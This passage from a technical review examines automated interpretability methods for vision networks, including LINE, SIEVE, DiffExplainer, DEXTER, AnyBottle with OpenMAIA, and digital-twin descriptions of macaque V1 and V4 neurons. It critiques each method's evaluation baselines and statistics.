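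In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran this test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. With about 2,000 trials for each model, these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

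The participants could choose the right image by elimination, without knowing what the feature detects. If the weakly activating images all show corn, the feature is evidently not a corn detector, and a new image of corn is probably the wrong choice.

The shortcut helped more on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, so their raw scores are not comparable. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline of 60 and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. But the reversal depends on correcting the scores by subtraction. Suppose instead that people either understand a feature and always answer correctly, or don't understand it and score at the baseline. Then they understood (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 57.5 per cent, of ResNet-50's features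 and 56.9 per cent of ViT-B/32's, which is nearly the same. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

In the matching test that MAIA's developers ran, people see no weakly activating images, so this shortcut doesn't apply. But a vague description such as "animals" would be enough to pick the right set of images whenever the other three sets showed buildings, so the 25 per cent expected from random guessing may also be too low a baseline. Giving some participants the description of a different unit from the same layer would provide a fairer baseline.

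Colin and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice question with two tasks about features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's activations into more specific components than single neurons. In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Six vision transformers ranked similarly on both tasks, which suggests that the tasks measure real differences between the models.

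The researchers scored the written descriptions by how well CLIP matched them to crops from nine exemplars, so a description that is somewhat too broad may still score well. The clicking task avoids this problem because participants have to find the feature in an image they haven't seen before. It also shows that a rater's confidence is weak evidence. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but they were worse at locating those features than the features of any other model.

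## LINE: a fixed loop in place of a free agent

LINE (LLM-based iterative neuron explanations), from Zaigrajew and colleagues, repeats a single experiment, whereas MAIA chooses a new one in every round. In each round of LINE, a language model suggests a concept, an image generator draws it, and the program measures how strongly the unit responds to the pictures. If this works as well as an agent, letting the agent design its own experiments may not be worthwhile. LINE outscored three one-shot methods on a common benchmark, but nobody has compared it with MAIA. Most of LINE's labels also came from a fixed list, and the loop failed to find better ones.

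### One experiment, ten times

LINE keeps a scoreboard of ten concepts. To fill it, LINE runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the subject model and averages the unit's activations for each class. It then adds the names of the five classes with the highest averages, plus five random class names for variety.

In each round, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, receives the scoreboard and a list of its earlier suggestions, which it may not repeat. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and then suggests one concept of up to three words. In one of the prompt's worked examples, "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" have the highest scores, and the answer is "polka dots".

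The image generator SDXL then makes five realistic images of the concept, with randomly chosen camera angles and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on these images. If the score is higher than the lowest on the board, the new concept replaces the lowest-scoring concept. Otherwise, the program still adds the new concept but removes another at random, with lower-scoring ones more likely to be removed. The best concept always stays.

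After ten rounds, Llama receives the top three concepts and suggests a label for what they have in common. The program scores this label in the same way and returns the concept with the highest score overall.

Llama works only with words and numbers, never with an exemplar, a generated picture or a mask, and it cannot edit an image or choose a different test. These limits avoid some of MAIA's problems. There is no code to go wrong, one odd picture counts for only a fifth of a score, and Llama cannot accept a label that scored badly. But Llama cannot detect when SDXL drew the wrong thing, or when all five pictures share something the prompt didn't mention.

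LINE also allows updates only after higher activations, which turns an instruction in MAIA's prompt into a strict rule. Like MAIA, it therefore has trouble correcting labels that are too narrow.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues published the full record for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. The highest-scoring starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The others included "Christmas stocking" and "beer glass", which scored about 0.2.

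| Round | Llama's suggestion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | **1.46** |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 2, Llama's explanation was that the top concepts all had flat surfaces, but the low score ruled this out. Its explanation in round 3 was that they all involved the use of weights, and "weightlifting" scored far higher than any previous concept. ImageNet has no weightlifting class, so a method restricted to ImageNet class names could not have found this label.

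The remaining rounds produced nothing better. Three of the ten suggestions were already on the starting board, because the list of forbidden concepts covers only what Llama has suggested. "Weighted axis" is hard to draw, so its low score is weak evidence about the unit.

More importantly, the loop never established why pool tables had scored so well. After round 3, all of Llama's suggestions were about weights. The network classifies places, so the unit might respond to rooms where people both exercise and play games, or it might respond to two unrelated things. MAIA could have tested this with images of an empty gym, a weightlifter on a beach and a pool table in a field. Llama summarised the unit as "table-based exercise" because weightlifting and pool both supposedly involve physical activity with a table. Zaigrajew and colleagues think this label captures the unit's broader meaning. This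 is doubtful, since weightlifting needs no table and the label scored lower than "pool table" alone.

### Scores against one-shot methods

The table gives averages over six networks: two ResNet-18s, two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers. AUC and MAD are the two CoSy measures. The last two rows show variants of LINE.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | **0.95** | **3.71** | **0.047** |
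| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |
| LINE, starting labels only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE with another image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues describe agents as complex and harder to interpret, and present LINE as a simpler alternative, but they did not run MAIA or any other agent on the same units. Their results show that LINE beats three one-shot methods on CoSy, but don't establish that a fixed loop can replace an agent.

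LINE's average correlation is about 0.05. The published tables print correlations such as 0.47 and 0.24 with the note "×10⁻¹". These printed values must be ten times the actual correlations, because one variant of LINE has a printed value of 1.11 and no correlation can exceed 1.

A correlation of 0.047 means the label accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation across the dataset (0.047² ≈ 0.002). Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that LINE's labels match the full range of activations, not only the highest ones, but these numbers don't support that conclusion. LINE's lead of 0.006 over Describe-and-Dissect is also small, about two standard errors if each network contributed 100 units. On both networks trained to recognise places, one of the older methods had a higher correlation than LINE.

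The scoring may be partly to blame for the low values. It comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, who first converted SigLIP's similarity, s, into an estimated probability that the concept is in the image:

p = σ(a(s + b))

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants fitted to labelled photographs. This conversion brings the values for most unrelated images close to 0. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe correlating activations with the unconverted similarities. If they left out the conversion, small variations among unrelated images would have lowered every method's correlation. That would help explain why no older method exceeded 0.066 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, about a third of what CLIP-Dissect scored on a ResNet-50 in the crowdsourcing study that reran MAIA.

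A label that fits only a neuron's strongest activations leaves out most of what the neuron contributes. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31 per cent.

### What the loop adds

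The loop and the summary step supplied the winning label for only 25 per cent of units on average. For the rest, the winning label was an ImageNet class name that was already a candidate before Llama made any suggestions.

In the row for starting labels only, which uses no help from Llama, LINE has an AUC of 0.90, already 0.06 above CLIP-Dissect. The loop adds another 0.05. Since it changes the label for only a quarter of the units, those units must gain a lot, about 0.2 on average. The loop seems to matter a lot when the vocabulary has no suitable word, and not at all otherwise.

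Two further results fit this explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, generated labels scored highest for 39 per cent of the units in one layer of a network trained on places, compared with 14 per cent in an ImageNet ResNet-18, whose training classes were also LINE's vocabulary. When the team cut the vocabulary to a tenth of its size, the share of generated labels rose to as much as 58 per cent, while AUC fell by no more than 0.06.

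However, the loop raises correlation by only 0.002, and on three of the six networks the starting label did better than the final one. Llama's suggestions activate the units more strongly but don't predict their overall behaviour any better. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the score they chose, and suggest that future versions optimise something closer to correlation.

That score also gives LINE an advantage on CoSy. For a single unit, MAD subtracts a constant from the mean activation and divides by another constant, so ranking concepts by mean activation gives the same order as ranking them by MAD. LINE therefore optimises one of the benchmark's two measures directly. This probably explains much of the gap between LINE's starting labels and INVERT's. INVERT nominally had the same vocabulary but chose labels by AUC on photographs.

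The 25 per cent figure may be slightly too high as well. LINE scores its starting labels on photographs and Llama's suggestions on generated images, and CoSy found that class units respond a little more strongly to generated images. A suggestion could therefore narrowly outscore a starting label because SDXL draws the object more clearly than a typical photograph shows it.

### Changing the image generator

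LINE and CoSy both generate images with SDXL, which could raise LINE's scores. When the team replaced SDXL with FLUX.1-dev in LINE but not in CoSy, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the correlation barely changed. The shared generator therefore accounts for little of LINE's 0.11 lead over CLIP-Dissect.

On 100 units, images of the best concepts found with SDXL produced significantly higher activations than those found with Stable Diffusion 1.5, MAIA's default generator, but SDXL and FLUX did not differ significantly. Better images seem to help up to a point, which agrees with the MAIA team's experience with DALL-E 3.

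LINE takes six to nine minutes per unit on a data-centre graphics card. Image synthesis with SDXL takes up 88 per cent of that time and Llama 8 per cent, so a faster image generator would save far more time than a smaller language model.

### Removing the object from photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by taking real photographs that strongly activated a unit and using an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the object named in the label. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to nearly zero. MAIA's editing tool could not run this test on real photographs.

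The team doesn't report how often the test succeeded across a large set of units. Sometimes the editor left the object in place or changed something else, and for one unit an apparently successful removal raised the activation. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution, which seemed to lower activations by itself.

LINE's test also lacks a control. Removing a volcano from a landscape takes away much of the picture, so a unit that responds to mountains, or to a dramatic skyline, would also respond less. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would show how much of the drop is due to the edit itself. Replacing the volcano with an ordinary mountain would be even more informative. An agent with the same image editor could choose that comparison after seeing the first result, whereas LINE's procedure ends with the removal.

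### Units that respond to several concepts

LINE is badly suited to polysemantic units, because it returns only one concept and its search tends to stay close to the highest-scoring concept so far. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. LINE would probably label it with some winter sport. Even if "husky" appeared on the scoreboard, LINE would not return it, because dog-like animals activate the neuron less strongly than skiing does.

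The scoreboard includes some of this information, and Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend that auditors report all of it. They also tried joining the top three concepts into one label with "AND", which raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the loop had produced, but raised AUC only from 0.95 to 0.96. They did not make this the default because the three concepts are often synonyms or make the label hard to read. "AND" also misdescribes a polysemantic unit, which responds to each of its concepts alone.

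### Checking labels without a loop

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, keep the test on generated images but drop the repeated suggestions. Their method, SIEVE, has three steps:

1. **Select.** The program divides a unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is below 10, it treats the unit as having no clear function and doesn't label it.
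2. **Hypothesize.** It crops the top 20 images to the most active region and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two best-matching concepts for each group from a fixed list.
3. **Verify.** Stable Diffusion draws pictures of each concept, and the program measures the activation rate, the share of pictures that activate the unit more than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do.

For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the exemplars suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rates were 0.26 for the first description and 0.98 for the second, so SIEVE rejected the first. Describe-and-Dissect always returns its best candidate, whereas SIEVE can reject a candidate outright, though it doesn't then search for a better one.

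On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and 51 per cent for Describe-and-Dissect. But part of this lead comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the score. They discard every hypothesis below the average rate and average the rest. If four hypotheses have rates of 20, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, the average is 65, and discarding the first two raises it to 90 without improving any label. Without the verification step, SIEVE scored 73 per cent. SIEVE also skips units without a clear function, which are presumably the hardest to label.

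The network's output units provide a fairer test because their true labels are known. Ji and colleagues measured how similar each method's labels for these units were to the class names. With the same word list, SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787. Without verification, SIEVE scored 0.766. Checking labels on generated images therefore raised SIEVE from below CLIP-Dissect to about the same level, although CLIP-Dissect generates no images.

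The activation rate also shares a weakness with CoSy's AUC, since a label that is too narrow can score 100 per cent. The rate depends, too, on what the generator can draw. On a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's rate fell to 75 per cent, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike the aerial photographs.

### Searching for prompts by gradient

Iteration is possible without a language model that reasons about scores. Because the image generator and the classifier are both neural networks, a program can calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the classifier's output. It can then adjust the prompt step by step to raise the activation.

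Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, applied this to the vector that represents the prompt inside the generator. They look for the vector t that maximises

average over z of φ(G(z, t))

where G(z, t) is the image generated from random noise z and prompt vector t, and φ is the unit's activation. Using new noise at every step keeps the result from depending on one lucky picture.

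For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the search produced flowers without bees for the class "bee" and an American flag for "flagpole". MAIA found no bias for "flagpole", but it was studying ResNet-152, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show how the methods differ. MAIA had to propose a cue and then get the generator to draw it, while the gradient leads to a strong cue whether or not anyone suspected it.

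DiffExplainer can also sort a class's internal features into core and spurious ones. It generates images that activate both the feature and the class, and classifies the feature as spurious if the object takes up too little of the picture. For classes whose five main features were all core or all spurious according to human annotators, its classifications agreed well with theirs, in over 80 per cent of cases for living things. For mixed classes, agreement was only about 50 per cent, which is roughly what chance would produce. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the annotations. They also found that some runs got stuck and produced unclear images.

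The vector DiffExplainer finds usually doesn't correspond to actual words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the search return real words. BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The program then adjusts a single vector at the start of BERT's input, which changes the words BERT predicts.

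The signal from the classifier is weak by the time it has passed back through the generator. DEXTER therefore remembers the word that has worked best so far for each blank and adds a second objective:

loss = −log p(class) − Σ log p(best word so far)

The first term rewards images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the second rewards BERT for returning to words that have worked. In one run for the class "patio", the search passed through "head", "book", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before reaching "patio".

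Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts by generating 100 images from each and counting how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. They used 15 classes with only core features among the top five and 15 with only spurious ones.

| Prompt | Core classes (%) | Spurious classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| DEXTER, without the second objective | 8.1 | 15.5 |
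| DEXTER | **87.9** | **63.0** |

The search adds 20 points when the classifier relies on cues other than the object itself, but almost nothing when it relies on the object, because naming the object is then enough. The size of that gain is uncertain, since there are only 15 classes and results vary widely between them. The pattern is plausible, though, and resembles LINE's, where the loop helps only when the obvious word is missing.

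The two methods often give different labels for the same feature. For five core features of the class "daisy", DEXTER labelled four "daisy" and one "flower". LINE labelled them "sulphur-crested cockatoo", "ground beetle", "spiny", "daisy" and "tick spider". LINE's concepts activated features more strongly than DEXTER's on average, so its stranger labels may be informative. A sulphur-crested cockatoo is white and yellow, like a daisy, and the feature with that label may respond to this combination of colours. A picture of a white and yellow teapot would test this, but neither program can add such a test on its own.

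DEXTER needs access to the classifier's gradients, while LINE and MAIA need only its activations. DEXTER must also differentiate through its image generator, so it uses the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 to keep the computation manageable. Its search takes about ten minutes per class.

### Using the words to describe and reduce bias

Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to make two classifiers less dependent on spurious features. The first classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and its words were "sea", "seas", "lake" and "harbor" for one class and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the other. The team used CLIP with these words to find training photographs whose background was unusual for the bird's class, then retrained the classifier with extra weight on whichever group it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent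 after ordinary training and 89.9 per cent with true group labels. The second classifier recognises blonde hair in a dataset of faces where few of the blonde people are men. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent after ordinary training and 90.0 per cent with true group labels.

These are strong results for four words per class. The DEXTER paper calls the method data-free, but only the search for words is, since the retraining used the full labelled dataset. A rival method that takes its keywords from captions of misclassified photographs did about as well on both tasks. The gradient search is therefore most useful to an auditor who has the model but not its data.

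DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to the class, GPT-4o mini captions each one, and a second instance of GPT-4o mini summarises the captions and judges whether the class is biased. To check that the classifier uses the cues named in the reports, the team took one visual cue from each of 30 reports and added it to a plain prompt containing the class name. This raised the average share of images assigned to the right class from 65 to 81 per cent. The share fell clearly for only one class, "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing.

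The harder test used two classifiers that sort faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. The team trained one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For the biased classifier's younger group, the report listed skin tone and idealised facial features before a slight focus on men. Human raters gave it 4.2 out of 5, but they had read in the question that the classifier had a gender bias towards men, so they knew which sentence to look for. Someone without that information could not have told which of the three suspected biases was planted. Finding out would take a further experiment, such as showing the classifier men and women of the same age and skin tone, and DEXTER's fixed pipeline has no step for that.

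## Open-source backbones and new kinds of unit: OpenMAIA, AnyBottle and monkey neurons

MAIA ran on GPT-4V and SAIA on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commercial models that outsiders can use only through their makers' services. Repeating the experiments costs money, and the model may no longer be available. For example, *AnyBottle* used GPT-4o mini in an older method that had relied on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, because OpenAI had retired that model.

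OpenMAIA is a version of MAIA built on open-source models. Josep Lopez Camuñas, Christy Li and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Two of the five authors had helped build MAIA. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe OpenMAIA as giving a multimodal language model the same kinds of tools as MAIA, for finding exemplars and generating and editing images. Wolfgang Stammer and colleagues used it in *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, to name a new kind of unit.

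### Replacing GPT-4V

AnyBottle's backbone is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. It designs the experiments and describes images for the agent. FLUX.1-dev replaces Stable Diffusion 1.5 for generating images, and FLUX.1-Kontext-dev replaces InstructPix2Pix for editing them. Everything runs on the team's own hardware.

When Oikarinen and colleagues reran the original MAIA, the open models they tried could not write working code. Newer models are better at this, but the interface also places fewer restrictions on their code. MAIA had to put each experiment inside a single function with a fixed name. Li and colleagues dropped this requirement for SAIA, which can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. They also replaced MAIA's fixed output formats with one function that displays any text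 or image. The prompts in *AnyBottle* include the same display function and free-form code blocks, so the interface may partly explain Qwen's success.

A small backbone still required workarounds. The 15 exemplars didn't fit into Qwen's context window of about 32,000 tokens, so the agent starts from a written summary of the top four. If the summary mentions dogs on a lawn but not their pointed ears, the agent has to discover the ears by experiment. The prompt also includes several reminders that the dogs, cats and grass in its code examples are not evidence about the unit. The developers probably added these reminders because the agent had copied details from the examples into its labels in earlier runs.

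The backbone's effect on the quality of descriptions is still unknown. Li and colleagues used Claude for both SAIA and their MAIA-style baseline, and AnyBottle does not compare OpenMAIA with the original MAIA or with a one-shot method. Each team also changed the image tools and the interface when it changed the backbone. AnyBottle does show that a model small enough to run locally can complete the loop and produce names, some of them good.

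### Choosing which concepts to name

The units in AnyBottle come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of those patterns. Because only a few can be active at once, each pattern tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

AnyBottle's dictionary has 8,192 patterns, which the developers call concepts. The subject model, a variant of CLIP, produces a vector of 512 numbers for each patch of an image, and the autoencoder describes each patch with 12 concepts. A concept's activation on the whole image is its highest value on any patch, so the agent can query a concept just as MAIA queries a neuron.

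AnyBottle builds a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first converts an image into concept activations and then predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. A person can see which concepts led to a prediction and change their weights. Both are much harder with thousands of concepts, so AnyBottle keeps only those the task needs.

To choose them, the program compares the bottleneck with a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same CLIP features. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far. It takes the 200 images with the largest remaining errors and finds the patches that the teacher relied on but the bottleneck ignored. From the concepts active on those patches, it shortlists up to 30 and adds the one with the highest score:

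score = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

Here c lists the concept's activations on all images, and R contains the remaining errors. Suppose there is one output and four images, with errors of 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. A concept with activations of 1 on the first two images and 0 on the others scores (0.6 + 0.4)/√2, or 0.71. One that also has an activation of 1 on the third scores 0.5/√3, or 0.29. The program ranks the first concept higher because it is active only where the bottleneck's output is too low. In a run on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that improved chainsaw recognition.

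The table gives the average number of concepts kept and the difference in accuracy between the bottleneck and its teacher.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 varied objects | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 | 10 animals, 10 machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 vehicles and machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
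| ISIC-7 | 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

*AnyBottle* refers to naming a "few dozen" concepts, but only the easier tasks use so few. The saving is still large. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid for MAIA with GPT-4o, naming all 8,192 concepts would cost about $5,300 to $9,500, compared with $22 to $39 for the 34 used for Imagenette. A local model has no fee per call, but its computing time falls in the same proportion.

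### Good names, loose names and a fuel nozzle

For each selected concept, the agent can run experiments for up to 25 rounds before the software prompts it to conclude. It can see which patches activate the concept, and it is instructed to find out whether shape, texture, colour, a single part or the background drives the response. For example, it can remove the colour from an exemplar and check whether the concept still activates. It returns a label, a description and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

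The prompt also lets the agent answer immediately if the exemplars seem decisive. The name is then a one-shot description based on a summary of four pictures. The developers don't report how often this happened or how many rounds a typical run took.

They do show five randomly chosen concepts per dataset, each with the ten test images that activate it most. Most of the names fit the images. "Erect pointed animal ear at top of head" describes all ten images for a concept in Dogs-10, and "round funnel/trumpet-shaped flower corolla" does the same for one in Flowers-102. Some concepts are looser, such as "vehicles / means of transportation" in Machines-15, which covers several types of vehicle.

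The agent named one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", which is wrong because it is too narrow. Several of the concept's top images show handles that more plausibly belong to chainsaws, and the concept appears to respond consistently to mechanical objects with a handle. MAIA made the same mistake with its underwater image. Asking for a picture of a chainsaw would have exposed the error. The developers call this a "single-pass name", which suggests that the agent may not have run such a test, although they describe the procedure as a full loop of experiments.

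These examples are a spot check by the system's developers, covering 30 of about 870 concepts. Comparing a name with a concept's top images tests recall, so it can't reveal that the name is too broad. AnyBottle's numerical measure of concept quality doesn't help, because it ignores the name and scores only how similar the top images are to one another. The developers acknowledge that the names still need to be verified.

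They recommend that a person review every name before anyone uses the model for an important decision. Names can be wrong, and even a correctly named concept may be a bad basis for a prediction. AnyBottle selects concepts that reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher relies on a spurious feature, the bottleneck probably will too. For example, the skin-lesion model includes a concept named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin". Even if that name is correct, a dermatologist would want to know why hair affects the diagnosis.

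At a minute per name, the review would take about half an hour for a small model such as the Imagenette one, and more than seven hours for the skin-lesion model. The skin-lesion model also needs the review most, because its concepts were the least consistent of the six datasets and general-purpose image generators may be poor at drawing skin lesions for the agent's experiments.

Evidence from language models gives little reason to expect an agent to name such concepts much better than a one-shot method does. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines explanations by Delphi, a non-agentic program, for 50 sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and judged that 38 per cent failed because they were too broad, too narrow, wrong or unreadable. They then built an agent to fix these faults, with tools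 for testing hypotheses and for changing the model's behaviour through a feature. The agent only matched Delphi's scores, and human experts scored lower than both. The experts may have scored lower because people are worse at this task, or because the scores don't measure what makes an explanation good.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

The same tools can describe biological neurons if there is an easy way to find out how a neuron would respond to a new picture. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 of macaque monkeys. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process vision, and V4 is an intermediate one. Rott Shaham is a co-author, but the method is a fixed pipeline, not an agent that picks its experiments. Each stage runs once per neuron, and a failed test doesn't lead to a new hypothesis.

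The pipeline queries a "digital twin" instead of the living neuron. The twin is a neural network trained to predict the neuron's recorded responses to photographs. The researchers kept only neurons whose twins predicted responses to unseen images reasonably well (a correlation above 0.4). These made up 84 per cent of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52 per cent of those in V4, so the results may not hold for the excluded neurons.

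The pipeline has four steps:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the program selects the 15 most activating and the 15 least activating.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Gemini reads the captions and proposes which visual features excite the neuron and which suppress it. The researchers use the second description only for neurons that are active enough at rest for suppression to be visible.
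4. Gemini turns each description into 15 prompts, the image generator Imagen 4.0 draws them, and the twin predicts the responses.

The researchers work from captions because language models are good at comparing texts, while vision-language models are poor at comparing many images. They prompt for concrete features rather than categories, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye. This suits V4, where one neuron responded to eye-like shapes.

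Before scoring an image, the program rotates it, shifts it slightly and changes its size by up to 10 per cent, and keeps the version with the strongest effect. A description passes if the response to its best image falls in an extreme part of the range of responses to the 1.2 million photographs. The baseline applies the same adjustments to random photographs.

| Area | Description | Required percentile | Passed (%) | Random baseline (%) |
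|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Exciting | Above 95th | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | Exciting | Above 99th | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4 | Suppressing | Below 5th | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1 | Exciting | Above 95th | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | Exciting | Above 99th | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1 | Suppressing | Below 5th | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the baseline is probably too low. With 15 random photographs per neuron, at least one would exceed the 95th percentile for about 54 per cent of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The 8.8 per cent baseline therefore can't be based on the best of 15 photographs, whereas the descriptions are scored on their best image. The same calculation gives 14 per cent at the 99th percentile, and the adjustments would raise that figure. The real advantage over chance is smaller than the table suggests, though probably still substantial.

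The test also can't check whether a description gives the right edge angle, which is one of the main things a V1 description should get right. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, but the program tries rotations over the full circle, so a description of a vertical edge would pass even if the neuron preferred horizontal ones. Lad and colleagues needed the rotations because image generators can't reliably draw an edge at a given angle.

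They regard the V1 results as a check on the method, because the descriptions recovered known properties such as orientation and contrast without any built-in knowledge of neuroscience. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they asked Gemini about orientation and scale in the prompt, and its training data presumably included a great deal about V1.

A more basic limit is that the twin both selects the photographs and evaluates the result. If it wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to glossy surfaces, the top photographs will be glossy, Gemini will propose glossiness, and the new images will pass the twin's test. The V4 twins are weighted combinations of features from a ResNet-50, so strictly speaking the pipeline describes artificial units that imitate neurons. Gemini, Imagen and that ResNet also learned from images much like ImageNet's, so they could agree for reasons unrelated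 to the monkey. The researchers acknowledge this and say the next step is to show the generated images to live animals. In earlier work, the predictions of similar twins held up in such tests.

They also want to turn the pipeline into an agent. Querying a twin takes almost no resources, so an agent could run hundreds of experiments on it and pass only the best-supported predictions to a laboratory. The neuron that responds to eye-like shapes would be a good place to start. Gemini described the shape correctly, but the generated images didn't capture the fact that background colour doesn't affect the neuron's response. An agent could vary the background while keeping the shape fixed, then replace the eye with a marble to test whether the neuron needs an eye to respond.
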